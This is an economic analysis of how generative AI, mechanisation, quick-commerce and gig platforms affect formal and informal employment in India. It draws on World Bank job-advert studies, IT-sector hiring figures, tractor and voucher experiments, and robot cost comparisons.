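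The Brazilian studies differ on whether education protects workers from informality. Ulyssea and Ponczek found almost all the damage among low-skilled workers, whereas Dix-Carneiro and Kovak found similar changes in joblessness and informality across education levels. Even if the first result is right, skilled workers may have been spared only because they were harder to replace with imports, so it is weak evidence that education would protect them from AI that can do their work.

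The export studies may apply to AI better than the studies of robots adopted by domestic employers. India sells office services to foreign companies, so an insurer in Chicago could use AI to process claims that people in Chennai used to handle. As in Colombia, the jobs could disappear without any local employer adopting the technology. Comparing cities might reveal the loss, because office work clusters as factories do, but it would not show any change that affected the whole country equally.

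AI is also likely to spread faster than robots. The world had 4.66 million industrial robots in use in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier, and Faber cites an estimate that installing a robot costs another 40–150% of its purchase price. An office that already has computers can start using AI without rebuilding anything, although connecting it to old records still takes time. Faster change leads to more dismissals, because firms have less time to shrink by not replacing people who retire, and it puts more people in search of the same informal work at once.

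Brazil's tariff cuts are a better guide to a fast shock than robots are, because the government made them in five years. They also show that the effects of a shock can last long after it ends. But India's path may differ from the Brazilian average. More than half of India's salaried workers have no written contract, which suggests that labor law is weakly enforced. In the parts of Brazil where enforcement was weak, unemployment hardly rose, so officials could see little sign in the unemployment rate that formal jobs were disappearing.

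## What has generative AI done to jobs in India and similar economies so far?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, generative AI has probably reduced hiring for some office jobs in India, but there is little evidence that many Indians have lost jobs to it. In South Asia, adverts for call-centre work and for entry-level jobs exposed to AI have fallen relative to adverts for other work. But India's largest IT companies have started growing again. Almost all the evidence comes from online job adverts, company figures and surveys of registered firms, so little is known about the effects on informal workers.

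### Who uses AI

By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries, the group that includes India, according to the World Bank. The gap between whole populations is wider because fewer people in poorer countries are online. Just over 60% of South Asians used the internet in 2023, according to the World Bank's *South Asia Development Update* (2025). At that rate, 4.7% of internet users would be about 3% of the population.

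Firms in poorer countries also use AI less. The World Bank found that 10% of surveyed firms in six developing countries used AI agents or automated workflows, compared with 24% in the United States. An AI agent is software that carries out a task of several steps without a person directing each one. The survey covers only formal firms with five or more workers, so it leaves out vegetable sellers and unregistered workshops. If such formal firms employed a quarter of a country's workers, and those using these tools were of average size, 2.5% of the country's workers would be in a firm that uses them. The share would be higher if large firms adopted them first, but still small.

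These averages can be misleading for India. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) notes that adoption is highest in information technology and professional services, where India has many export jobs. Those jobs also depend on how much AI foreign customers use.

### Job adverts since ChatGPT

The World Development Report's main evidence on displacement comes from *Who Takes the Hit?*, a background paper that the World Bank credits to Huang, Liu, Wang and Yu. The paper uses 555 million online job adverts posted between early 2021 and mid-2025 in 84 countries, half of them high-income. It compares adverts for occupations that AI could more easily replace with adverts for other occupations, before and after the release of ChatGPT.

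This comparison is more convincing because it adjusts for each occupation's overall exposure to generative AI, which helps separate jobs AI could replace from jobs it could assist. It also adjusts for how strongly hiring in each occupation responds to interest rates, which were rising when ChatGPT came out. In high-income countries, job adverts for the more replaceable half of occupations fell by an average of 5.8% relative to the rest, and the gap grew over time, according to a summary by AMRO (2026), an economic research office for East and South-East Asia. In poorer countries, the effect was much smaller and statistically insignificant.

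An average for poorer countries probably understates the effect in India. Among countries with similar incomes, the declines were larger where people used generative AI more, had more schooling, spoke better English or specialised more in digital services trade. India has a large English-speaking workforce and a large outsourcing industry.

The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* supports this. It draws on 28 million job adverts from 2020 to 2025, the vast majority of them Indian. It measures exposure to AI with the Felten index and uses the IMF's θ score to identify jobs in which AI is less likely to complement the worker. The table shows the changes after ChatGPT's release.

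| Type of job | Compared with | Relative change in adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Call-centre agents | Machine operators | −24% |
| More exposed jobs requiring only secondary education | Less exposed jobs requiring the same education | −24% |
| Entry-level jobs as exposed as software development | Entry-level jobs as exposed as an electrician's | −21% |
| Business services jobs | Other jobs | −35% |

Advertised pay in business services also fell by 8% relative to other jobs. Exposure made no difference to adverts for senior jobs or for jobs requiring a degree. Adverts for lawyers, teachers and architects, whose work scores high on both exposure and θ, followed much the same trend as adverts for less exposed jobs.

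These are relative changes. Adverts for even the most exposed occupations with little complementarity grew by 41% on average, while those for the least exposed grew by 96%. Adverts for the exposed group were therefore 28% below where they would have been had they kept pace (1.41 ÷ 1.96 = 0.72).

### Why firms with foreign ties cut back more

The World Development Report estimates that monthly job adverts in South Asia fell by about 20% for the most exposed white-collar occupations that AI can readily replace. It also estimates, using data from 196,202 South Asian firms, that moving from fairly low to fairly high exposure (from the 25th to the 75th percentile) reduced adverts across all kinds of hiring by 1.6%. These estimates can both be right if AI has sharply reduced adverts for a small group of occupations and had little effect on the rest.

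The slowdown was larger among firms with more global connections. The World Bank compared local affiliates of foreign multinationals, South Asian firms that already had foreign customers, and South Asian firms that had none. Its economists suggest that a multinational can easily move an automated task to another country, while a local firm has fewer options and may also be slower to adopt AI.

A slump in American demand could produce the same pattern, since it would hurt firms with American customers most, but higher output per worker fits the export data better. India's technology exports kept growing rapidly up to mid-2025 while hiring slowed, according to the World Bank.

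The timing also raises doubt, because adverts for exposed jobs in South Asia fell immediately after November 2022, when few firms could have had time to replace call-centre staff with a new chatbot. Some managers may have stopped hiring in anticipation, but the end of a boom in technology hiring probably caused part of the drop. The gap in high-income countries is better evidence of an effect from AI, because it grew as firms adopted the tools and the tools improved.

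The adverts are an uneven record of hiring. Adverts for the least exposed occupations roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, but the number of people hired for those jobs can't have grown that much. The count started during the pandemic, and employers of manual workers may also have begun advertising online later than software companies did. If so, some of the apparent decline in exposed jobs comes from factories advertising for machine operators they used to find through friends and relatives.

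Evidence from the United States is another reason for caution about the entry-level result. *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, 2026) analysed 368 million American job adverts and found that those for the most exposed occupations fell by about 8.6% relative to others. It found no change in the mix of junior and senior jobs after ChatGPT's release. South Asia may differ because its junior office staff do a lot of routine work for foreign clients, but the fall in entry-level adverts needs to be confirmed with data on actual employment.

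We can learn little from these studies about clerks who work off the books. They probably get their jobs through people they know, so if AI led employers to hire fewer of them, the number of job adverts wouldn't fall.

### What earlier AI did to Indian hiring

Firms in India were already using AI in the 2010s, mainly to make predictions from data. *AI, firms and wages* (Copestake, Pople and Stapleton, 2021) studies its effects using about 15.5 million service-sector job adverts posted on the country's largest jobs website between 2010 and 2019. The paper counts firms as adopting AI if they advertised for machine-learning skills. Adverts for these skills rose from 0.37% of the total in 2015 to 1.03% in 2019.

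A growing company might hire AI specialists and call-centre staff at the same time, which would hide any displacement. To get around this, Copestake and colleagues looked at the jobs each firm had advertised at the start of the decade and measured how far those jobs overlapped with tasks in AI patents.

They then used only the growth in AI hiring that this overlap predicted. Among firms that advertised in both 2010–12 and 2017–19, each extra 1% of growth in AI vacancies reduced growth in other vacancies by about 3.6 percentage points and growth in the median wage offer by 2.6 points.

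These employers evidently cut back despite low wages, which weakens the argument that cheap labour will protect Indian office workers. But the firms hiring for AI were mostly large ones in a few big cities. Copestake and colleagues also left out the IT industry, because it produces AI as well as using it, and they couldn't count jobs at firms founded later in the decade. They therefore measured changes inside established firms and can't tell whether total employment fell.

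### Layoffs and hiring in Indian IT

India's five largest IT services companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The 2025 figure was low mainly because Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of the five, had decided to lay off nearly 20,000 people. TCS has since added employees for three quarters in a row and now has 598,056, according to Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026).

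Many of the new hires are graduates starting their first job. Over the six months, Infosys took on 8,000 of them, TCS at least 10,000 and Wipro about 1,000. HCLTech took on nearly 7,200, according to IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026). That makes about 26,000 graduates, 10,000 more than the five companies' total growth, so departures must have exceeded all other hiring by at least 10,000. The research firm UnearthInsight estimates only 12,000–13,000 graduates, which would eliminate that gap. If their own numbers are right, the companies are replacing some experienced staff with beginners.

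This seems to conflict with the fall in entry-level job adverts. The advert data end in early 2025, so hiring may have recovered since then. Large IT companies also recruit on engineering campuses, and those jobs may never appear on a jobs website.

The layoffs come from a wider group of companies. Business Today's *Tech layoffs in India in 2026* (2026) reports that more than 18,000 Indian technology jobs were cut or at risk during the year. Oracle's second round of layoffs reportedly affected up to 3,000 people in India, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Reshuffle* (2026). Cognizant may cut 12,000–15,000 jobs worldwide, most of them in India, according to Gupta's *IT layoffs* (2026), but these are reported plans, not completed dismissals.

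Even if all 18,000 jobs are lost, they amount to under 0.5% of the industry's pre-pandemic workforce, which Copestake and colleagues put at roughly 4 million. The five largest companies added close to 18,000 people in six months. However, the staffing firm Xpheno found that headcount at major Indian IT companies had fallen by 3% in 2026, according to Mathrubhumi (2026). That conflicts with the growth the five largest companies reported, but the two counts may cover different staff or months.

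### How much of the change is due to AI

The clearest link between AI and job losses is in routine technical work. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that layoffs outnumber replacements among people with five to 12 years' experience in manual testing, application maintenance and basic technical support. She said AI was reducing the need for such work, while hiring for AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering was growing by about 16% a year. She did not say how many people had lost jobs because of AI.

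Hiring also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. The number of open technology jobs in India fell 14% in a month to a 28-month low in June 2026. The Week's *India's active tech talent demand hits 28-month low in June* (2026) attributes the decline largely to changes in the American market and possible difficulties with US work visas. Two months later, IANS's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026) reported that demand for technology work had risen 10% in a year, though entry-level IT jobs had eased. Monthly counts like these are too erratic to show a gradual effect from AI.

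Weak demand can also be a result of AI. Foreign clients now expect Indian suppliers to do more for less money because AI makes the work cheaper, according to VCCircle's *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (2026). If a bank in London renews a contract that employed 100 people in Pune but insists on a 20% lower price, the supplier might do the work with 80 people and AI, and report weak revenue to its investors. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) lists AI-led pricing, economic uncertainty and geopolitics as reasons for poor demand, but the companies' accounts don't separate their effects.

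People can also blame automation for job cuts it didn't cause. A company that cuts staff to pay for AI investment may describe the cuts as part of its AI strategy, even though no software has taken over the work.

If AI were replacing many workers at Indian IT companies, revenue might grow faster than headcount. Gaurav Vasu, who runs UnearthInsight, sees little sign of this, with headcount growing by 3–4% and revenue by 2–4%. This is good evidence that the companies aren't keeping large gains from AI, but weaker evidence that AI isn't saving labour. If AI halves the time a job takes and the client halves the price, revenue per worker stays the same while output per worker doubles.

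Indian IT firms report that AI has had a mild effect on jobs. *AI and Jobs*, a study for the Delhi think tank ICRIER, surveyed 651 of these firms in 10 cities between November 2025 and January 2026. It reports no large-scale job losses, but a modest, widespread slowdown in hiring, mainly at entry level. Demand grew fastest in the occupations most exposed to AI, and software divisions slowed their hiring less than other parts of the business.

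This doesn't necessarily contradict the World Bank's finding that adverts for software developers fell. The World Bank compared developers with workers across the economy, such as machine operators, while the ICRIER survey compared them with other staff at IT firms. Developers can be in less demand than machine operators but in more demand than their firms' office administrators. The ICRIER survey missed firms that had closed, and managers may prefer to describe job cuts as slower hiring. It therefore doesn't provide enough support for its forecast of substantial net job creation.

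In an October 2026 white paper, researchers at the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, an engineering university in Chennai, explain why the effects are hard to count. They distinguish jobs done mostly by AI, with a person mainly checking the work, from jobs done mostly by a person with AI's help. They examined examples from outsourcing, manufacturing, small businesses, sanitation, finance, law and software, and concluded that employers had redesigned every job in the sample instead of simply eliminating it.

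The sample can't show how common either kind of change is. The researchers present their categories as hypotheses for later fieldwork, according to IANS's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs* (2026). A redesigned job can also employ fewer people. For example, a company that had ten agents answering customers might need only two to check an AI system's replies.

The available figures therefore don't support a precise estimate of Indian jobs lost to AI. AI has probably contributed to the decline in routine testing and support work and to lower contract prices, but no one knows how many of the 18,000 jobs it accounts for.

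### Office jobs that may never appear

The larger loss may be of clerical and administrative jobs that poorer countries have not yet created. Such work has historically offered stable employment and a chance of promotion, and these countries might have expected to create much more of it as they grew. The ILO calls the danger that they won't a "white-collar bypass", according to People Matters' *30% of global jobs exposed to GenAI*.

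Forecasts usually multiply exposure scores by current employment, so they leave out jobs that AI prevents from being created. Suppose clerks make up 4% of India's 616 million workers and, without AI, would have made up 7% in 20 years. If the workforce stays the same size, that is about 18 million additional clerical jobs. If AI keeps the share at 4%, none of those jobs is created, but no clerk is dismissed and such a forecast would record no loss.

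Such jobs were growing before generative AI arrived. World Bank economists ranked industries by their exposure to AI, using the scores from Gmyrek and colleagues, and compared employment in two years between 2012 and 2023 for each country. In low- and middle-income countries, the most exposed industries' share of employment rose, while the least exposed industries' share fell. ChatGPT came out near the end of that period, so the figures mostly show the growth that AI now puts at risk, although the World Bank's heading for the result, "Employment in developing countries has increased in sectors with the highest AI exposure", could sound reassuring.

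These industries can be important even where they employ few people. In Kenya, information technology, professional services and finance provided only 2% of jobs between 2006 and 2019 but 19% of economic growth. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have also tried to become exporters of office services, in a region where educated young people already struggle to find work.

Women could lose a great deal. Gmyrek and colleagues found that a higher share of women's jobs than men's involves tasks AI can do, particularly in clerical work, as highlighted in THE Journal's *Report Finds AI Will Reshape Work More than Replace It* (2026). In India, where men are more exposed, women would mostly lose future opportunities. These matter because salaried women earn, on average, nearly three times as much as self-employed women.

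Young people also need junior jobs to qualify for senior ones. Webindia123's *AI could change how young employees start their careers in India* (2026) reports that the IIT Madras researchers describe repetitive junior work as "an apprenticeship" because it gradually teaches the judgement that a senior employee needs. If each company saves money by leaving this training to its competitors, there may eventually be too few people able to check what AI produces.

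The strongest evidence that this is already happening in South Asia is a 24% relative fall in adverts for exposed jobs that require only secondary education. School leavers who might have answered phones have fewer ways into office work, while the graduates joining Infosys and HCLTech already had better prospects. But the adverts cover only a few years, and clerical work might have grown slowly anyway as ordinary software replaced typing and filing.

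Avoiding AI might not preserve the jobs. Liu, a World Bank economist who worked on *Who Takes the Hit?*, argues that countries slow to adopt it may find it harder to create good jobs. An Indian outsourcing company that refuses to use AI could lose its contracts to a competitor that uses it. Adopting AI may keep the contracts in India, but with fewer junior staff on each.

### What technology workers' pay supports

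Technology workers buy meals, taxi rides, childcare and building work, much of it from informal workers. The World Bank estimates that jobs exposed to AI make up 22% of employment in South Asia but 42% of wage earnings. On those figures, workers in exposed jobs earn on average about two and a half times as much as other workers, so losing an exposed job reduces spending more than losing another job does.

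The effect on informal workers depends on how much of technology workers' pay reaches them. Suppose a software tester earns ₹100,000 a month and spends 20% of it on goods and services from informal workers. That ₹20,000 is slightly more than the average self-employed man earns in a month. If all 18,000 technology jobs at risk in 2026 paid this much and disappeared, informal workers would lose ₹360 million a month in sales, about as much as 20,000 self-employed men earn on average.

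Both the salary and the spending share are assumptions. The real loss would probably be smaller, because some of those dismissed will find other work quickly and others will have severance pay to spend. One Qualcomm employee in India claimed to have received two months' notice pay and a month's salary for every year of service, according to Gupta, though the company hasn't confirmed this. Spread over 346 million self-employed Indians, a loss of this size would be too small to notice. But technology jobs cluster in cities such as Bengaluru and Hyderabad, so a few neighbourhoods could bear much of it.

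Headcount alone can't show whether this spending is rising or falling. Suppose ten experienced employees on ₹100,000 a month leave an office and 16 graduates on ₹30,000 replace them. The company now employs six more people, but its monthly wage bill has fallen from ₹1 million to ₹480,000. The man selling lunch outside may do better because he has more potential customers, while the woman who cooked and cleaned for two of the families that lost a salary may have to look for new employers.

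## Can informal workers be displaced when no one lays them off?

Informal workers can be displaced without being laid off. A machine can take over casual tasks, a competitor that uses AI can win a shop's customers, and a delivery app can use an algorithm to cut pay or change who gets the work. The best Indian evidence is about machines replacing casual labor, and it comes from tractors rather than AI. It is harder to say how much AI contributes to the losses of shopkeepers and riders.

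### Tractors and the women who weed

Between 1999 and 2011, the number of tractors in India rose from two million to six million. *Gendering Technological Change* (Afridi, Bishnu and Mahajan, 2020) found that women lost more work to this change than men did, even though tractors mostly prepare land, a job in which women supplied less than 10% of the labour.

Farmers may buy tractors where workers are already leaving, so comparing districts with many and few tractors could mislead. The economists therefore used only the part of mechanisation that soil type could predict, since loamy soil suits deep ploughing better than clay does and makes tractors more useful. They found that each extra percentage point of mechanisation reduced women's labour per hectare by 0.7%, while the effect on men's was close to zero. Mechanisation rose by 32 percentage points over the period, which implies a fall of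 more than 22% in women's farm labour.

Women lost work because deep ploughing leaves fewer weeds, and they did much of the weeding. No machine took over the weeding itself, so an automation exposure score based on a weeder's own tasks would have missed this loss completely.

Soil might affect women's work in other ways, such as by making land more fertile. But according to slides that Afridi, Bishnu and Mahajan presented in 2024, loamy districts had similar wages, crop yields and female farm labour to other districts before the tractor boom, after adjusting for other differences. They estimate that women's labour fell by 2.4% per percentage point, more than three times the 2020 estimate, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

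A later version of the study, *Gender and Mechanization*, reports that women's work outside farming did not increase to make up for the loss. Saha, Gulati and Bird also used soil to study mechanisation in *Agricultural Mechanization and Gendered Structural Transformation in India*. They found that men moved into other farm or non-farm work, while fewer rural women took part in the labour force. The unemployment rate does not count women who are outside the labour force.

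### A lottery for machine hire

An experiment in the southern state of Karnataka gives firmer evidence on a smaller scale. For *Mechanizing Agriculture*, Caunedo and Kala (2021) ran a lottery among about 7,100 farmers in 190 villages before the main 2019 growing season. Winners got vouchers to hire tractors and attachments from rental centres. The vouchers were worth ₹2,100, enough for about two hours' hire, for farmers with less than four acres, and ₹3,500 for the rest. Some winners took half the value in cash.

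Winners used machines for 1.4 more hours per acre, all to prepare land. The table shows what happened to the number of days people worked per acre over the season.

| Type of worker | Days per acre without a voucher | Change with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Hired women | 38.0 | −4.4 days (−11.6%) |
| Hired men | 27.8 | No significant change |
| Men in the farmer's family | 14.5 | −2.3 days (−16%) |
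| Women in the farmer's family | 9.0 | −1.5 days (−16.6%) |

Nearly all the work that hired women lost was in stages after land preparation, where farmers used almost no machines. This fits the weeding explanation.

Family members also worked less on the farm, but they mostly benefited. They had fewer labourers to supervise, and their households' non-farm income rose by 3.6%. The hired women just had fewer days of paid work. At the 2025 average of ₹315 a day for women's casual labour, 4.4 days per acre is worth about ₹1,390.

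Caunedo and Kala surveyed the farmers but not the women those farmers hired, so the women may have found work elsewhere without the survey recording it. Other work would have been easier to find in the experiment, where many neighbouring farms had no voucher, than if every farm in the district had mechanised at once.

### Small shops and ten-minute delivery

A kirana, or small neighbourhood grocery, can lose its customers to a company its owner never deals with. Quick-commerce companies such as Blinkit, Zepto and Swiggy Instamart deliver groceries within minutes from "dark stores", small warehouses closed to shoppers. Their sales have reached about ₹1.08 trillion, and they have 5,026 dark stores, according to an industry study reported in *Quick Commerce Grows 4x Faster Than Traditional Ecommerce* (2026).

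JP Morgan surveyed 50 grocers in Mumbai suburbs that have more than half of the city's dark stores. About 60% said their sales had fallen, and most of those blamed quick commerce, according to Kohli's *Sales dip at 60% of Mumbai's offline grocery as quick commerce grows*. The survey was small and deliberately covered areas where quick commerce was most likely to hurt shops, so it is weak evidence about village shops.

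A fall in sales can cause a larger percentage fall in income. Suppose a grocer sells ₹200,000 of goods a month, keeps 12% of that as her margin and pays ₹8,000 in rent, which leaves her with ₹16,000. If her sales fall by 20%, her margin falls to ₹19,200 while the rent stays the same, so her income falls by 30% to ₹11,200.

The national claims are harder to trust. A distributors' federation says quick commerce has closed about 200,000 kiranas, 45% of them in the largest cities (Outlook Business, *Nearly 2 Lakh Kirana Stores Close*). The federation's members sell to these shops, so it has an interest in the outcome. A traders' confederation estimates that there are 30 million kiranas, so the closures would be about 0.7% of the total. Many small shops close every year anyway, so the figure would be easier to interpret alongside the usual number of closures and openings.

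The confederation also says that quick commerce has taken 25–30% of a grocery market that kiranas used to dominate, according to Business Today's *Indian kirana stores feel the heat as quick commerce sees rapid rise* (2024). That can't be true nationally if kiranas held about 91% of the market in 2025, as Open Magazine's *Quick Commerce vs Kiranas* reports. The magazine expects their share to fall to 86% in 2030. The brokerage Emkay Research is less optimistic and expects a share above 65%, according to Bajpai's *Why kirana stores may still hold over 65pc market share* (2026).

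A small average loss can include large losses for some shops. The research firm Datum Intelligence expected $1.28 billion of kirana sales to move to quick commerce, according to Outlook Business' *46% Quick Commerce Buyers Reduced Buying from Kirana Shops*. Spread evenly across 30 million shops, that is about ₹4,000 of sales each, a trivial sum if it is a year's loss. If the loss fell on only one shop in 20, each of those shops would lose about ₹80,000.

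### How much of this is due to AI?

AI probably accounts for only a small part of the business small retailers have lost to quick commerce so far, though there seems to be no reliable estimate. A traders' confederation blames foreign capital, which it says lets quick-commerce companies run at a loss and sell below cost. Storyboard18's *Small retailers under threat as quick commerce surges* reports that a retailers' federation blames discounts, fast delivery and aggressive marketing. Software that predicts orders and sends the nearest rider can reduce waste and delay, but a company could still open warehouses and hire riders without it.

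AI may matter more once quick commerce companies end their discounts, because lower running costs would then help decide whether they survive. Lokmat Times' *Convenience now primary driver of retail choices amid quick commerce surge* (2026) reports that the accounting firm Grant Thornton Bharat found in April 2026 that over 70% of consumers would keep using quick commerce even with smaller discounts. About 51% said they relied less on kiranas than a year earlier.

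Better evidence may come from IIM Bangalore's *DPIIT Study on the impact of e-commerce platforms on small shopkeepers*, a five-month project that India's industry department commissioned in March 2026. The researchers planned to measure shops' customers, sales and finances. To isolate AI's effect, they would also need to compare delivery companies that use it to different degrees.

### When an app changes the pay

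AI has a more direct role in setting the pay of delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers. The World Bank reports that Uber uses machine learning to forecast demand and adjust fares for about nine million drivers worldwide. Its algorithms also decide who gets which trip and whether a driver's account stays open. Uber can see every driver's trips, but drivers see only their own, so a driver whose income drops can't easily tell whether there are fewer customers, the company has cut his rate, or other drivers are getting the better trips.

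The company can also offer people different pay for the same job. In Human Rights Watch's *Algorithms of Exploitation* (2026), a courier in Edinburgh says that if he turns down an order for £3, the rider beside him may get it for £3.50 or £4. A traditional taxi company could also bargain with each driver, but it would need a manager to do it, while an algorithm can do it thousands of times an hour.

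Human Rights Watch interviewed dozens of platform workers in several countries, including India, where it estimates there are around 12 million such workers. Workers said that unpaid waiting took up 30–50% of their hours. If a company signs up more riders and waiting rises from 30% to 50% of a ten-hour shift, a rider's paid time falls from seven hours to five. His income falls by 29%, even though the rate per order stays the same. The company benefits because there is always an idle rider nearby, and it pays him nothing for waiting.

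Ravi, a rider in Delhi, said he earned ₹2,000 for an 18-hour shift, before petrol and other costs. That is ₹111 an hour, about twice the average for male casual labourers, assuming their daily wage of ₹455 covers eight hours. The higher pay helps explain why people take the work, although Ravi is only one rider and his costs could absorb much of the difference. He also said the company cut riders' earnings and fined them if they missed a ten-minute deadline. In January 2026, after nationwide protests, the Indian government moved to restrict ten-minute delivery guarantees.

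Algorithms don't always leave workers worse off. The World Bank points out that consistent rules can be fairer than a supervisor's whims. Problems arise when workers can't see the rules, challenge a decision or find another buyer for their labour. In Brazil, platform workers earn more on average than other workers, according to national statistics cited by Harvard Kennedy School, although longer hours or vehicle costs could explain some of the difference. IDinsight's *Wheels of Work*, a study of app drivers in India, Indonesia and Kenya, describes research on gig work in poorer countries as new and often unrepresentative, with reported pay varying widely between studies.

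A pay cut isn't strictly displacement if the rider still makes the delivery himself. Drivers who work outside the apps are a clearer case. One Beirut driver told Human Rights Watch that he had a salary and a company car until 2015, when Uber arrived and his employer closed. He joined Uber and earned well at first, but fares fell and waits got longer as more drivers signed up.

### Paid to film the housework

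Robots could eventually displace people from manual work that a chatbot can't do. Robot developers hope to use first-person footage to teach machines to copy human movements. In Chennai, a 25-year-old housewife straps a smartphone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes. The data company Objectways pays her ₹250 (just over two dollars) for an hour of video, according to Geo News' *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026), an AFP report.

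The pay is high by local standards. An hour of filming earns about four-fifths of what the average woman in casual labour makes in a day. It may fall, because almost anyone with a phone and a kitchen can do the work. The World Bank argues that a few large buyers and a huge supply of workers hold down pay in data labelling, a related job in which people tag images and text for AI companies. Some Kenyan labellers earned $1.32–$2.00 an hour in 2023, barely above the minimum wage.

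Other people film in studios and factories. One engineering graduate folds towels in a fake apartment and records about 90 videos a day, each around four minutes long. A Bengaluru woman who makes flower garlands by the roadside has also worn a camera, and she expects problems for the next generation of people doing work like hers. The head of Objectways said robots were supposed to take over some jobs so that people could do better things. Manish Agarwal, who runs another data company, denied that robots would steal jobs and imagined a welder in India managing a robot in Prague.

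The recordings show that companies are willing to pay to train robots this way, but they are weaker evidence that the robots will work. The people who make the recordings are rarely the ones with the most to lose. If robots learn to fold towels and cut fruit, the loss will fall mainly on the women who do housework for other families, and the developer won't need to pay for the footage again.

The World Bank has modelled how many occupations and workers would be exposed to AI if it reached manual work. In its moderate scenario, which it considers the most likely, 2.5% of the occupations not yet exposed become exposed each year. About 25% of workers in low- and middle-income countries would then be in exposed occupations by 2035. In the advanced scenario, breakthroughs in robotics raise the yearly rate to 10%. Three-quarters of occupations and more than half of these countries' workers would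 then be exposed by 2035.

The rates are assumptions rather than estimates of how fast robots are improving. The economists also ranked occupations by their exposure to generative AI, which is a poor guide to whether robots will be able to lay bricks before they can clean kitchens. The scenario is more useful as a warning that today's low exposure figures depend on robots remaining poor at manual work. The World Bank expects the pace of adoption to matter more than technical progress, and few employers will buy a robot that costs more than hiring a person.

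### When would a robot cost less than a casual worker?

The basic comparison is between a casual worker's hourly wage and

robot's hourly cost = (price ÷ years of use + yearly running costs) ÷ useful hours a year

A useful hour is the amount of work a person does in an hour, so a robot that works at half a person's speed for eight hours does four useful hours.

Prices for humanoid robots are uncertain. An opinion column, *The hidden cost of India's AI boom* (Datta, 2026), cites an unnamed study's claim that India could make them for $16,500 each. This is weak evidence, and a buyer would probably pay more than the manufacturing cost. But if an employer could buy a capable robot at that price, it lasted five years, and power, repairs and supervision cost another 20% of the price each year, the robot would cost $3,300 + $3,300 = $6,600 a year. At eight useful hours a day for 300 days a year,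 that is $2.75 an hour, or about ₹256.

The average man in casual labour earns ₹57 an hour and the average woman ₹39, assuming an eight-hour day. The robot costs about 4.5 times as much an hour as the man and 6.5 times as much as the woman. The table shows how the result changes with the number of useful hours, and its last two columns give the price at which the robot would cost the same as the worker.

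| Useful hours a year | Robot's cost per hour | Price to match a man's wage | Price to match a woman's wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 (half a person's speed) | ₹512 | $1,800 | $1,300 |
| 2,400 (eight hours a day) | ₹256 | $3,700 | $2,500 |
| 6,000 (20 hours a day) | ₹102 | $9,200 | $6,300 |

The robot costs more than the worker in every row, even though the assumptions favour the robot. Few building sites or kitchens have 20 hours of work a day. A contractor who needs six men on Monday and none on Tuesday would still be paying for the robots on Tuesday, whereas he can send casual workers home without pay. This makes casual labour especially hard for a robot to undercut.

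This is a good argument that low wages will delay humanoid robots in India. It is less convincing for specialised machines, which can do the work of many people. In the Karnataka experiment, tractors replaced some of the work of hired women even though the women's wages were low. An extra 1.4 hours of machine hire cost roughly ₹1,470 at the voucher rate and saved 4.4 days of the women's work, worth about ₹1,390 at 2025 wages. The comparison is rough because the hire price dates from 2019. The farmer's family also saved nearly four days of its own time. Renting let farmers with two acres use a machine they could not have afforded to buy.

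### Cheaper robots and foreign rivals

Low wages also offer only temporary protection if robot prices keep falling. On the eight-hour assumption, the price would have to drop by 78%, from $16,500 to about $3,700, to match a man's wage. If wages stayed the same, that would take about seven years with prices and running costs falling by 20% a year, or about 14 years at 10%. Rising wages would shorten that time, so a government that raised casual workers' pay would also give employers more reason to automate.

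Indian exporters could lose work sooner, because their foreign rivals pay much higher wages. The column's figures imply that American humanoids cost about $61,000, or $10.20 an hour on the same assumptions. That is above the $7.25 minimum wage in Texas but well below the $16.75 that Human Rights Watch gives as a living wage there. A factory owner in Texas might therefore buy a robot years before one in India would.

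A robot that costs $10.20 an hour couldn't undercut an Indian labourer who earns 61 cents. But a $16,500 robot that worked 20 useful hours a day would cost $1.10 an hour, 49 cents more than the labourer. A factory close to its customers could use that robot to win the order if it saved more than 49 cents per hour of labour on shipping, tariffs and delays, even though the robot would be too expensive to use in India. Comparing a robot's cost with the Indian wage is therefore the wrong test for export work, because a robot in another country can do the job. American factory robots displaced some workers in Mexico this way.

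The World Bank expects AI to shift trade towards countries with plenty of capital, because AI is expensive to produce and substitutes for labour. In Datta's example, a company using the GE brand moved a production line back to the United States and now runs it with robotic arms, cameras and self-driving carts. One production line can't establish a trend, and tariffs or politics may have influenced the decision.

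If an Indian clothing exporter lost orders this way, it might dismiss some registered workers, but it could also just stop sending pieces to women who stitch at home. Those women would lose work to robots in another country. Bricklayers and cooks have less to fear from robots abroad, since nobody in Patna can import a finished wall or a hot lunch. Their risk depends more on what robots cost in India.

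## Can AI raise the earnings of informal workers?

AI could also help informal workers earn more, as the World Bank and NITI Aayog both hope, but there is little proof so far that it does. In the most informative trial of an AI adviser for small businesses, in Kenya, the adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue or profits. Farm advice has a better record, but the strongest Indian trial tested automated phone messages, not generative AI.

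### From using AI to earning more

Getting an AI tool, doing a task better with it and earning more as a result are separate outcomes, but people who promote AI for poor workers often treat them as one. A vegetable seller might have a chatbot on her phone and never use it for her work. If it does help her predict how many tomatoes she will sell, she earns more only if she then buys fewer that rot and doesn't have to pass the saving on to her customers.

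Evidence that people use AI is the easiest to collect. The charity GiveDirectly offered a ChatGPT-powered chatbot to 832 people in rural Rwanda, along with cash grants of about $1,000 each. GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* reports that recipients sent about 25 messages per person between November 2025 and April 2026, on family conflicts as well as business. This shows that very poor people will use AI if they can get it, but not whether they earned more.

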